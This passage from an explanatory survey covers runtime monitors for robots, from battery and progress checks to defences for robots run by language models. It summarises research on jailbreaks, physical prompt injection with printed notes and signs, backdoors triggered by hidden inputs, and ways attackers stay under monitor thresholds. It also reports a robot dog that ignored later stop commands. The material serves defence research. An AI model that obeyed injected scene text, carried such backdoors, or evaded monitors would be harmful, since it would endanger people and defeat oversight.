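always (the robot is driving to its destination **and** level ≤ 30% **implies** time until the command to drive to the charger < θ)

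The gap between 20% and 30% is a reserve. The researchers assume that about 10% of the battery's capacity will get the robot to the charger from anywhere.

A single message can prove that the robot has broken the 20% rule. The other rule is harder to check because, in ordinary language, it only requires the robot to *eventually* go to the charger once its battery is low. Suppose the level drops to 29% at 14:00 and the robot is still driving to its destination at 14:10. It hasn't broken the rule, because it could turn towards the charger at 14:11. The same is true at every later moment, so no finite recording can prove a violation. The deadline θ solves this, because if θ is 30 seconds and the robot has not sent the command by then, it has broken the rule whatever it does afterwards.

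The monitor for this rule is a simple state machine:

1. It waits for a message that shows the robot driving to its destination.
2. It reads the next battery level. If the level is above 30%, it returns to step 1. Otherwise it sets a timer to θ.
3. It counts the timer down by one at each tick, the signal that starts a new evaluation of the tree.
4. If it detects the command to drive to the charger, it returns to step 1. If the timer runs out first, it reports a violation.

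At ten ticks a second, a deadline of 30 seconds means a θ of 300. The battery limits how long the deadline can be. If the robot uses 1% of its charge per minute and the longest drive to the charger takes seven minutes, the 10% reserve leaves three minutes for the robot to react.

The monitor runs in parallel with the rest of the software. The researchers used a feature of YARP, a messaging system for robots, that intercepts messages and passes them to the monitor. On a robot with ROS 2, the monitor could subscribe to the relevant topics. *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper, explains that the team wrote the monitors by hand, although software could generate them for common types of rule. Because the monitors don't check whether the messages are accurate, an intruder who falsifies the battery reader's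 replies can prevent an alarm.

### The battery experiments

The team ran two experiments in simulation and one on a real robot.

In the first simulation, they set the battery level to 10% by hand while the robot was running, and the monitor for the 20% rule reported a violation. In the second, they put a bug into the skill that checks the battery, so that it treated any level above 20% as sufficient, and then set the level to 25%. The robot kept driving to its destination, and the monitor for the charger rule reported a violation. The second result is more interesting because the battery reader worked and the tree followed its logic. The monitor detected the faulty skill by comparing the battery level with the robot's commands.

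The real robot was R1, a humanoid on a wheeled base. It was on its way to the charger with a low battery when a person playing a malicious user took over with a joypad and drove it elsewhere. R1 resumed its journey, and the person drove it away again. After several such interruptions, the battery fell below 20%, and the monitor reported a violation.

Of these experiments, this one came closest to a behaviour-level attack, but the monitor detected the diversion only indirectly, through the low battery it caused. If a thief had driven the robot into a van while its battery was still 60% charged, the monitor would not have raised an alarm. The charger rule would not have helped either, because it requires only that the robot *send* the command to drive to the charger, and R1 did so. A rule about the robot's distance from the charger could have raised the alarm much earlier, perhaps after the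 first diversion.

All three experiments are demonstrations. The papers report no false alarm rate and no average detection delay, and the simulation had no sensor noise.

### Monitors that can change what the robot does

The 2021 monitors could report a violation, but the tree could not react to it. In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) therefore made the monitor's verdict available to the tree. Their software translates a rule into an automaton, a set of states with permitted transitions between them. As the robot runs, the monitor tracks which states are still possible. If none remain, the robot has broken the rule, and the tree can switch to another action.

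Serbinowska and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that flies across a grid with obstacles and normally moves two squares at a time. One monitor reports when the planned move would hit an obstacle, the other when the drone is about to turn straight back. In either case the tree shortens the move to one square. The rule against turning back prevents an endless loop in which the drone starts one square from its destination and overshoots it in both directions. "The drone must eventually arrive" has the same problem as the original charger rule, because no finite flight can violate it. They replaced it with a rule that the drone can break in a single move.

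They also used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model. It confirmed that the drone avoids obstacles when both monitors are present. The checker found that the drone could crash without the safety monitor and get caught in a loop without the other monitor. Proving that the drone always arrives was much harder. That proof took about 25 minutes on a 9-by-9 grid, and the team didn't complete it for any other grid. They stress that the monitors correct specific flaws in this drone's tree and would not make every tree safe.

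Two newer tools make it easier to check a behaviour tree before a robot uses it. *AS2FM* (2025) translates behaviour trees and ROS 2 communication into state machines for statistical model checking, which uses many simulated runs to estimate how likely a robot is to satisfy a requirement. *BehaVerify* (2026), by Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, combines the 2024 monitors with their earlier verification software in a tool that anyone can install. When they recreated a drone example from another group's work, the tool found a previously unreported violation of a battery-priority rule.

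*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that are already running. It follows ROS 2 actions, which handle long tasks such as driving to a place. (These are different from the actions in a behaviour tree, though a tree's action often starts one.) A program sends a goal, which the robot's software accepts or rejects. If the software accepts the goal, it reports progress until the task succeeds, fails or is cancelled. ROS 2 spreads this exchange over five channels, and the monitor uses the goal's identification number to group the messages that belong to the same task.

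How the monitor can intervene depends on the stage the task has reached. It can reject a new goal before the robot starts. Once the robot is moving, the monitor has to request cancellation, because blocking the progress reports would hide the movement without stopping it. In a simulated test with a mobile robot arm, the monitor allowed the robot to drive only when the arm was in a safe position and rejected new arm movements while the robot was driving. This required no changes to the navigation or arm software. The monitor slows communication, since each message has to wait for a verdict. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured this delay with tasks run one at a time, so it could be longer when several run at once.

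### The moved boxes, in numbers

The robot's progress is the most useful thing to monitor for the alley theft. Suppose the delivery robot has 600 metres left to travel home at 1 metre per second. It should arrive in 600 seconds, and its owner has set Colledanchise's timeout T to 900 seconds to allow for ordinary delays.

A progress monitor doesn't wait for the deadline. It compares the remaining distance with what the original plan predicted for that moment:

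lag(t) = R(t) − (R₀ − v × t)

R₀ is the length of the route at the start, v is the planned speed, and R(t) is the length of the robot's current route home after t seconds. The monitor raises an alarm when the lag exceeds 120 metres. In this example, the thieves force four detours, each adding 40 metres to the route.

| Time | Event | Planned distance left | Actual distance left | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
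| 50 s | First detour | 550 m | 590 m | 40 m |
| 100 s | Second detour | 500 m | 580 m | 80 m |
| 160 s | Third detour | 440 m | 560 m | 120 m |
| 220 s | Fourth detour | 380 m | 540 m | 160 m |
| 240 s | None | 360 m | 520 m | 160 m |

The progress monitor raises its alarm at 220 seconds. At 240 seconds, the robot has 520 metres left instead of the expected 360, but the timeout monitor still has 660 seconds to run. If thieves take the robot in the alley at 300 seconds, the timeout expires ten minutes after the theft. If the timeout monitor runs on the robot and the thieves switch it off, the timeout may never expire, so a timeout should run on another computer.

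The progress monitor needs to measure progress against the original plan. If it switched to the new plan each time Nav2 replanned, the lag would reset to zero after every detour. The monitor also needs the robot's correct position. If spoofed GPS signals make the robot appear to be on schedule, the monitor detects no lag, which is one reason to run it together with the residual checks on the sensors.

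Lag builds up for harmless reasons too. A robot that stands still behind a crowd loses 1 metre per second, so a wait of just over two minutes triggers the alarm. One long detour around roadworks can also trigger it. The owner can choose the limit from records of normal errands. If 2% of them exceed 120 metres and the robot runs ten errands a day, the owner gets a false alarm about every five days. With a limit of 60 metres, the alarm would have gone off at the thieves' second detour, at 100 seconds, but there would be more false alarms. The alarm shows only that the errand is going badly, so someone still has to work out whether thieves or roadworks are responsible.

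### Attackers who stay within the rules

Most of these monitors have been tested on faults, not attacks. The tests used a battery level changed by hand, a bug in a skill, a drone that overshoots and an arm in the wrong position. The only adversary was R1's joypad user, who didn't try to avoid the monitor. Unlike faults, thieves can adapt to a threshold. In the earlier version of the errand, the main street was 300 metres long and the route through the alley was 400 metres. If the thieves block the other streets close to the start, the lag is only 100 metres, and a monitor with a limit of 120 metres raises no alarm.

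The owner could make this theft harder by adding more rules, such as a limit of two forced detours per errand or a ban on the alley after dark. But a monitor can only report violations of rules that somebody thought to write beforehand, and the battery rules contain nothing about theft. The patrol robot deceived by printed fire extinguishers would also pass a progress check, since it visits every checkpoint on time and finds an "extinguisher" at each.

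Written requirements can also contain mistakes. A team that overestimates its robot's battery might set the limit at 10% when the robot needs 15% to get back. Even a monitor that works correctly would then enforce the wrong limit. Similar problems arise when a language model writes the plan, because a monitor can check whether the robot carries out the steps but not whether they were a good idea.

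Harmful tasks that satisfy every rule are the hardest to detect. Once the nurse has taught the care robot a painful lift, that lift is the expected behaviour. The robot performs it as planned and on time, so a monitor that compares the robot's behaviour with its plan finds no difference. Colledanchise writes that learning methods of the time could not detect hidden malicious intent in a demonstration. A limit on the force the robot applies to a patient might catch some painful lifts, if someone with medical knowledge sets the limit and the robot can measure the force.

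The 1,000 pizza orders around the hospital break no rule either. The delivery vehicles' progress monitors might raise alarms once the traffic jam forms, but by then the ambulances are stuck in it too. No single robot can tell how many vehicles are heading for the same few streets, so an earlier warning would have to come from a monitor that counts them across all 50 pizzerias.

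## Checking the decisions of robots run by language models

Writing a monitor's rules in advance is even harder when a robot takes requests in ordinary language, because a user can ask for almost anything. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, determines what the robot should do, and the monitor may have to check a decision that none of its rules cover.

### Plans in words and direct movements

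Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe two designs that give a monitor very different things to inspect. (LLM stands for large language model.)

In one design, the language model receives the request and a description of the surroundings, then writes a plan. Each step uses a function that the robot's developers provide, such as "go to" or "pick up". For the medicine errand, the plan might be to go to the pharmacy, collect the bag and go home. Ordinary navigation and arm software then carries out each step.

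The other design uses a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Several times a second, it typically outputs a short row of numbers for how far to move and turn the gripper and how wide to open it, so it can pick up the bag without producing the words "pick up the bag".

| Evidence for the monitor | Model that writes a plan | Model that outputs movements |
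|---|---|---|
| Request and camera images | Yes | Yes |
| Intended steps | Yes, before the robot moves | Usually not |
| Stated reasons | Often | Rarely |
| Next movement | Only after other software computes it | Yes, a moment before it happens |
| Actual speed, force and position | Yes | Yes |

If a robot's plan ends with throwing medicine away, a monitor can stop the robot before it carries out the first step. If a vision-language-action model controls the robot, the monitor may have no evidence of the problem until the arm is moving towards the bin.

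### Harmful requests and text in the scene

Two projects from 2024 showed that safety training for chatbots does not reliably protect robots. RoboPAIR automates jailbreaking, which means writing requests that get past a model's refusals. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, such attacks made even commercial robots behave dangerously, for example by colliding with people or blocking emergency exits. BadRobot applied similar attacks to other robots controlled by language models and also produced unsafe behaviour. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which text prompts alone led a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as places for an explosive device.

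These attackers gave the robot instructions as a user would. Other attackers don't need that access, because a robot with a camera can read text in its surroundings and the model may treat the text as an instruction. Researchers call this behaviour-level attack physical prompt injection, and it needs no more equipment than the printed fire extinguisher.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, measured how often attacks using printed notes succeed on a sorting task. They photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note below the baskets, then asked each model to plan how to put a fruit in the blue basket. With 20 different notes, three layouts, three wordings of the command and ten repetitions, each model faced 1,800 attacks. An attack counted as successful if the model chose what the note's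 writer wanted. The experiment tested only the plans, and no robot moved.

The researchers then tried three defences.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text covered before the model gets the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

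The averages combine notes with very different success rates. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while those that claimed official authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Surprisingly, the models were easier to mislead when the command spelled out the sorting rule. On Gemini, the success rate was 41.2% with the rule and 21.3% with the shortest command. Samarakoon and colleagues think this is because the notes could overwrite an explicit rule.

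Covering the text worked every time, but a robot that fetches medicine has to read the label on the box. Another option is to search the model's explanation of its plan for mentions of the note. The explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. However, Gemini also mentioned it in many trials where it refused to obey. The paper's figures imply that only about 58% of Gemini's explanations that mentioned a note came from successful attacks. That might be good enough for deciding when to ask a person to check the plan, as long as attackers don't find a way to keep the note out of the explanation. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test this kind of monitor.

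The three models are also fairly old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

Other teams have tested such attacks on real vehicles. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate above 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera, even when the distance, lighting and angle of the text varied or the image was blurred. The attacker did not know what the user had asked the model to do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs against models for emergency drone landings, driving and aerial tracking, and against a real robotic vehicle. Their signs consistently worked better than earlier attacks. According to UC Santa Cruz, the attack on a small robotic car worked indoors in good and bad lighting, and the team planned to test it in heavy rain.

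### The robot dog and the toy knife

Two demonstrations from 2026 attracted press coverage that went somewhat further than the evidence.

*Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, covers a talk on "kinetic prompt injection" by a team called BT6 at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026. The team used a Unitree Go2 robot dog with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model and influenced the robot only through its own camera and microphone. In one test, phrases spoken nearby could make the system choose more aggressive behaviour. In another, the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read a QR code containing a hostile instruction. The report gives no success rates. It also doesn't describe an injury or say how far an attack on a person went, although its headline says the robot attacked someone after people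 merely talked to it.

BT6 also describes a failure in which the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of earlier input, so an operator can't be sure that it will stop when told to. The team analysed the Go2's firmware and found a skill called "attack_people", a command that switches off obstacle avoidance, and conventional flaws that allow remote code execution. The camera and microphone attacks did not need those flaws.

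The other case comes from IROS 2026, a robotics conference. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a hacked robot stabbed a "human" hand. The original paper, *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), describes an arm on a wheeled base rather than a humanoid, with a toy knife and a toy hand.

The attack plants a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker either supplies the training data or has access to the training itself. This training sets a small number of added parameters that adapt a general language model to a particular robot, and leaves the large model unchanged. The paper's success rates of 97.3% to 100% are for seven language models writing plans, although Koetsier describes a rate near 100% "across various robot models". The paper includes only one demonstration with a real robot,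 in which adding the trigger to a request to serve an apple produced a plan to cut the hand.

The seven models avoided harmful steps at least 99.4% of the time on requests without a trigger, so an owner who tests the robot on ordinary tasks would probably miss the backdoor. But the harmful plan is easy to read, since its last step mentions the hand, so a checker that doesn't share the compromised parameters has a good chance of catching it.

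### RoboGuard

Ravichandran and colleagues developed such a checker, called RoboGuard. It sits between the language model that writes the plan and the software that executes it.

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer gives RoboGuard general safety rules and a list of the robot's functions. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
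2. As the robot moves around, it builds a world model, a map that lists places, objects and the connections between them. RoboGuard gets each update.
3. A separate language model works through the rules one at a time and turns them into constraints for the current scene. If the map shows a person in the corridor, the rule against harm might become "never drive to the person's position".
4. RoboGuard writes these constraints in temporal logic, much like the rules of the battery monitors, and joins them into one requirement: φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy all of them.
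5. Software translates the proposed plan into the same notation and follows it action by action through an automaton built from the constraints.
6. If the plan satisfies the constraints, the robot carries it out. If not, RoboGuard substitutes a safe alternative.

The researchers aim to keep as much of the original plan as the constraints allow. However, their published algorithm replaces a plan that fails with the safety requirement itself, so it is unclear how much of a partly harmful task would remain.

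The separate language model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak can't reach it directly. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that whatever RoboGuard passes on satisfies the constraints. The remaining failures came from wrong constraints, which the proof doesn't rule out. In some tests, for instance, RoboGuard had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

The simulated experiments used seven harmful tasks, including colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. Ten phrasings of each task in three types of environment gave 210 trials per attack.

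| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR adapted to RoboGuard, with access to its internal state | – | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. These are strong results, and the small rise to 5.2% suggests that the defence doesn't depend on secrecy. But all five of RoboGuard's developers also developed RoboPAIR, so an attack by an independent team would be a useful test.

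RoboGuard's effect on ordinary tasks is less certain. The robot completed every safe task with and without RoboGuard, but only ten of these were on the real robot. With so few, RoboGuard could still cause up to 26% of safe tasks to fail, at the 95% confidence level. The tasks, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area, were also easy to recognise as safe. Asking the robot to bring a hammer to a carpenter would be a harder test.

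Each check takes one query to the language model and about 4,300 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15 queries and at least 20,000 tokens for an adapted attack. Some of the check's tokens are spent on step-by-step reasoning, which is worth keeping because removing it raised the attack's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in a separate test in office environments.

### Judging a plan step by step

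*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge directly whether a plan is malicious, whereas RoboGuard needs general rules from a designer. The group behind PROTEA also developed the toy-knife attack. They presented both the attack and the defence at IROS, according to Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*.

PROTEA is mainly designed to catch harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, put the cup on a table, do some unrelated chores and later serve coffee in it. PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects involved in the plan. It then checks one action at a time, using the history so far and an updated record of each object's contents or location. If an action looks malicious, the robot stops.

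The researchers inserted harmful actions into household plans from a simulator, then compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the same language model reads the whole plan at once.

| Language model | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, whole plan | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
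| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these models, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than a single reading did, and it raised more false alarms. For example, the models flagged a robot for approaching a bin or for throwing away clean towels. Three other models, which had caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans in a single reading, improved substantially with PROTEA. An operator therefore has to test the method with the model that will judge the plans. As with the fake-car detector CARLO, the share of correct alarms would also be lower outside the test.

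### Detecting failures without a readable plan

Neither checker can be applied directly to a vision-language-action model that produces no list of steps. *TrapVLA* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor in this kind of model. In the physical test, a robot arm with two cameras had to pick up an eggplant or a cup and put it somewhere else. The arm did the task when given ordinary instructions. When the instruction contained a trigger, the arm failed in one of four ways chosen beforehand: it closed the gripper too early, reached for the wrong spot, opened the gripper too early or released the object in the wrong place.

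Each of these looks like ordinary clumsiness to an observer, so a runtime failure detector for such a model has to use other signals. These signals differ in how likely they are to give a warning in time.

A detector could learn which patterns in the network's internal values tend to precede a failure. This might give a warning before the arm fails, but it requires access to the model and recordings of failures. A detector trained on ordinary failures could also miss a backdoor, which may produce different patterns.

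A monitor could have the model compute several possible movements for the same image and measure how much they differ. Wide disagreement suggests that the model is unsure, so this is a sensible check for unfamiliar objects. But a model trained to fail when a trigger appears may produce the wrong movement consistently, so the disagreement could stay small.

A third possibility is to compare the camera images with the progress the task should have made. If the gripper has closed and the cup is still on the table, something has gone wrong, whatever the cause. This check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it detects failures late. It would detect a dropped cup only once the cup is falling.

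A detector that performs well on accidental failures could therefore do badly on those triggered by an attacker. A useful evaluation would include both and report how many seconds before the harm the alarm sounds, because an alarm that sounds after the gripper opens is too late to stop the robot from dropping the cup.

### When the checker gets the same deceptive scene

A planner and its checker can make the same mistake, just as two detectors that share a camera can. The defence results from Samarakoon and colleagues suggest how often this happens. Their second check used the same model and the same photograph, including the note, but still stopped about 85% of the attacks that had worked on GPT-4o and 90% of those that had worked on Gemini. The checker had an easier job than the planner because it only had to compare a finished plan with the operator's command.

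But the remaining failures on Gemini were concentrated in notes that claimed a safety reason, and those on GPT-4o in notes that claimed authority when the command included the sorting rule. An attacker who knows this will use those notes, so the average success rate of 2.9% or 4.1% understates the risk.

RoboGuard avoids part of the problem because its separate model works from the world model and doesn't receive the user's request, but the world model still comes from the robot's own perception. In one of the real-robot tests, the user asked the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard set no constraint at first because the map contained no people. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the collision. If an adversarial patch had hidden that person from the object detector, RoboGuard would presumably never have added the constraint. Ravichandran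 and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised world model would cause safety failures and that preventing this requires separate protection for perception, such as the image and depth checks described earlier. PROTEA has the same weakness because it also relies on a correct description of the room.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

Barez argues that a robot's safety should not depend on the model being right. He proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter. Surve and colleagues similarly call for hard limits at the control level, along with checks on sensor data before any planning. Neither source tests these measures, but they make sense because a scanner can measure that something is half a metre away without identifying it, and a note on a table does not change that measurement.

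Limits on speed and location have to fit together. A robot that moves at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes with deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose the delivery robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it needs 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres to stop, so a stop zone of half a metre is just enough. At 2 metres per second, it needs 1.4 metres and would hit a person standing at the edge of that zone. If the speed limit is only an instruction to the language model, a malicious note might override it and make the stop zone too short. The limit should therefore be in the motor controller or a separate safety computer, where neither the model nor its plans can change it. The model should also have no access to commands such as the Go2's for switching off obstacle avoidance. An emergency stop should bypass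 the model too, because BT6 found that a robot may ignore later commands.

Simple limits would prevent only some of the harm in these experiments. A stop zone would prevent the collision with a person, and forbidden areas on the map could keep the robot away from emergency exits. These limits would not stop a robot from secretly watching someone from a safe distance or gently putting medicine in the bin. Those cases need a checker that considers the meaning of the task, such as RoboGuard or PROTEA.

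Limits can also get in the way of useful work. Barez points out that pouring boiling water takes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Similarly, a force limit that lets the robot that slices apples press hard enough to cut an apple can also let it cut a hand. A no-entry zone around the hand would help, but the robot would then need a sensor that can reliably tell the hand from the apple.

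## Joining security alerts with robot-level monitors

To connect an odd login with an odd journey, a robot's owner needs a system that uses both security data and data from the robot's monitors. The system could feed all the data to a single classifier, a program that labels each moment as normal or as an attack. It could also keep the IDS and the robot's monitors separate and compare their alerts, or use rules that restrict what the robot may do after an alert.

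### One classifier for network and physical data

Researchers at the University of Greenwich tested the single classifier on small robotic vehicles. Vuong (2017), in *Cyber-physical intrusion detection for robotic vehicles*, recorded eight measurements from a remote-controlled vehicle. Four described its computing: incoming traffic, outgoing traffic, processor use and data written to disk. The other four were physical: wheel movement, chassis vibration, power consumption and electric current.

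Physical data can help detect attacks on a vehicle's software or network because these attacks often change how it moves. Vuong flooded the vehicle with up to 63 megabits of traffic per second, compared with 0.005 in normal operation. The vehicle kept losing contact with its operator, and each time its fail-safe stopped it briefly. In a command injection attack, a second computer sent "stop" or "turn left" while the operator was sending other commands, and the conflicting commands made the vehicle jitter. One piece of malware delayed network traffic, which also caused frequent stops. Another kept the processor busy and had no visible effect on the vehicle's movement.

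For each attack, Vuong trained a decision tree, which classifies a moment by a series of simple tests, such as whether incoming traffic exceeds a limit. The table compares how trees that used only the computing data and trees that used all eight measurements performed on data held back from training.

| Attack | Accuracy, computing data | Accuracy, all data | Attack data missed, computing data | Attack data missed, all data |
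|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of traffic | 90.5% | 66.7% | 7.3% | 41.4% |
| Command injection | 72.8% | 82.0% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Malware that delays traffic | 79.7% | 80.9% | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| Malware that occupies the processor | 85.3% | 85.2% | 6.8% | 26.2% |

The physical data clearly helped detect command injection but made flood detection much worse. One likely reason is that the tree overfitted to the training runs. The flood stopped the vehicle at irregular moments, so the wheel and power readings may differ from one set of stops to the next. The same tree was 99.8% accurate on test data drawn from the same recordings as the training data.

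The tree for command injection also raised many false alarms. Even with all the data, it flagged 29.6% of the attack-free data points, far too many for an operator to check. A tree for a longer scenario that mixed floods and command injection did better. Adding the physical data raised its accuracy from 82.8% to 93.8% and cut false alarms from 25.9% to 4.6% of attack-free data points. However, the tree then missed 8.8% of the attack data, up from 3.5%.

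Vuong considers the shorter detection delay the most consistent benefit. Across the nine attack periods in the thesis, adding physical data to the tree cut the average wait for the first correct detection from 1.16 to 0.80 seconds. For command injection alone, the wait fell from 1.68 to 0.75 seconds. Collecting and processing the data seems to add about a second in each case. The improvement is a little less impressive than it looks, because a tree that flags many data points by mistake will flag one early in an attack by chance.

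These trees had to learn from examples of each attack. Bezemskij, Loukas and colleagues, in *Behaviour-based anomaly detection of cyber-physical attacks on a robotic vehicle*, trained a detector on attack-free runs only. Their vehicle drove itself along a 28-metre corridor with an uneven stone floor. For every data source, from the compass to the internal network, the detector learned the normal range of 11 characteristics, such as the highest value and the size of sudden jumps. During a mission, it added up the characteristics that were out of range. Some leave their range even in harmless runs, so the researchers gave each one a weight:

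w = 1 − (average number of anomalies per attack-free run)

A characteristic that was out of range in two of five harmless runs counted 0.6, and one that was never out of range counted 1.

The results give the area under the curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal case. This value is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

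| Attack | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet held near the compass | 0.938 | 1.0 |
| Old data packets sent again from outside | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rogue device on the internal network | 0.406 | 0.875 |

The detector caught the magnet, a purely physical attack, without any prior example of it. This is encouraging, but the perfect scores come from a small number of runs in one corridor. Unlike cardboard boxes, the magnet also falsified a reading, the compass heading, so the residual checks described earlier might have caught it too. Bezemskij and colleagues expect the detector to do worse if an attacker replays data recorded earlier in the same mission, because fewer measurements would then look unusual.

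The detector raised many alarms in some runs without an attack, and the team found that vibration had loosened the screws of a wheel holder. Detecting such faults is useful for maintenance, but operators can't tell from an alarm alone whether the cause is an attack or a mechanical fault.

Bezemskij (2017), in *Detecting cyber-physical threats against autonomous robotic systems in routine missions*, tried to separate the causes with a Bayesian network, a model of how events depend on one another. The network used the pattern of unusual data sources to compute the probabilities of normal operation, a cyberattack and a physical attack. Unlike the earlier detector, it needed labelled examples of attacks. It recognised cyberattacks best and physical attacks worst. Without the physical data, it recognised cyberattacks about as well but did worse on normal operation and physical attacks. Removing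 the computing data instead slightly improved its recognition of physical attacks. Like the result for floods, this suggests that an extra data source can act as noise, so a designer should test a combined detector against versions that use fewer data sources.

### Comparing alerts from separate detectors

An owner who already has an IDS and a progress monitor doesn't need to retrain either one. A third program can collect their alerts and look for related ones, such as alerts about the same robot that occur close together in time.

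Vuong tried a simple version before building the decision trees. Snort, a widely used IDS that compares packets with rules, monitored traffic for floods of similar packets. A separate program on the vehicle logged "Robot stopped" whenever the wheels stopped. During the first short bursts of the attack, 4 to 9 seconds into the recording, the vehicle stopped but Snort raised no alert, because the packets had not yet met the conditions of its rule. Snort detected the attack only from 13 seconds on, so the log provided the earlier warning. However, this was one simple attack, and a delivery robot that waits for pedestrians would fill such a log with harmless stops.

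The time allowed between two alerts has to suit the attack. A flood and the stops it causes are seconds apart, whereas a stolen login may come days before the theft. If the program allows days, it will group many unrelated alerts together. The detectors' clocks also have to agree. If the IDS's clock is 30 seconds fast, the flood can appear to start after the stops it caused. Vuong had to correct for such differences because the measurements came from several devices.

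Separate detectors are easier to replace, and an operator can see which alerts led to the alarm. But a program that combines their alerts can make the robot less safe if it waits for two before acting. Thieves who use only boxes trigger at most the progress monitor, so the IDS will never raise a second alert. A security alert should therefore make a robot-level alarm more urgent, but the lack of one should not cancel the alarm.

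### RIPS and System Modes

RIPS (Robotic Intrusion Prevention System), which Soriano-Salvador and colleagues built for ROS 2, goes further by letting an alert change what the robot can do. It consists of two programs, a monitor and an engine. The monitor is an ordinary ROS 2 node. Every half second by default, it reads the list of running nodes and topics, including each topic's publishers and subscribers. It also subscribes to topics that the owner selects. The engine checks this information against rules.

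Each RIPS rule has a condition and one or more actions. Some conditions, such as a limit on the number of subscribers to the camera images, concern the list of nodes and topics. Others concern the messages, which RIPS can search for known malicious code or pass to a program the owner has written. Rules can also respond to outside events, including alerts from Snort.

The actions can record a warning, run a command or raise the alert level for the whole robot. The levels are typically default, alert, compromised and halt. Normally only a person can lower the level, but if the owner marks a level as "soft", a rule can lower it by one step.

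Every level corresponds to a mode in System Modes, a ROS 2 mechanism that switches the robot's components between predefined modes. A file lists which components are active in each mode and with what settings. Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System*, published such a file for TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. It includes these settings:

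| Component | Default | Alert | Compromised | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Keep-out zone on the map | Off | On | On | Off |
| Laser scans | On | On | Off | Off |
| Movement commands to the base | On | On | Off | Off |

The application doesn't need any security logic. Nav2, for example, plans around the keep-out zone as it would around any other closed area.

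### From a Snort alert to a closed alley

Suppose the delivery robot has these modes, and its owner has marked the alley as the keep-out zone. Before the theft, the thieves connect a laptop to the robot's Wi-Fi and run a port scan, which tries many network ports to find out which services the robot offers.

1. Snort matches the packets with its rule for port scans and writes an alert to a file.
2. RIPS's engine regularly checks the rules for outside events. One of them searches Snort's files for the words "port scan" and applies only while the robot is at the default level.
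3. The words are there, so the rule records a warning and raises the level to alert.
4. The engine runs any scripts that the owner has written for this change and sends the new level to the monitor.
5. The monitor activates the matching System Mode, which switches off the camera images and switches on the keep-out zone.
6. Nav2 computes its next route with the alley closed.

If the thieves now put boxes across the main street and the side street, the planner has no route left, so the robot stays in a public street and can call its owner. The network alert has helped against a physical attack, although neither Snort nor the planner detected that the boxes were an attack. But this works only because the thieves used a laptop to run a port scan, without which the alley would have stayed open.

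RIPS could also combine the two kinds of evidence more closely. A single condition can't contain both a Snort alert and a test of a message, but rules can share variables. One rule could set a variable called "scanned" to true after a Snort alert. A second rule could then raise the alert level if "scanned" is true and the progress monitor reports a lag of more than 60 metres. The usual limit of 120 metres would still apply to all other errands. The owner would have to clear old alerts, because Soriano-Salvador and colleagues describe the Snort condition as true whenever the text it looks for is in the alert file, so a port scan from last month would still count.

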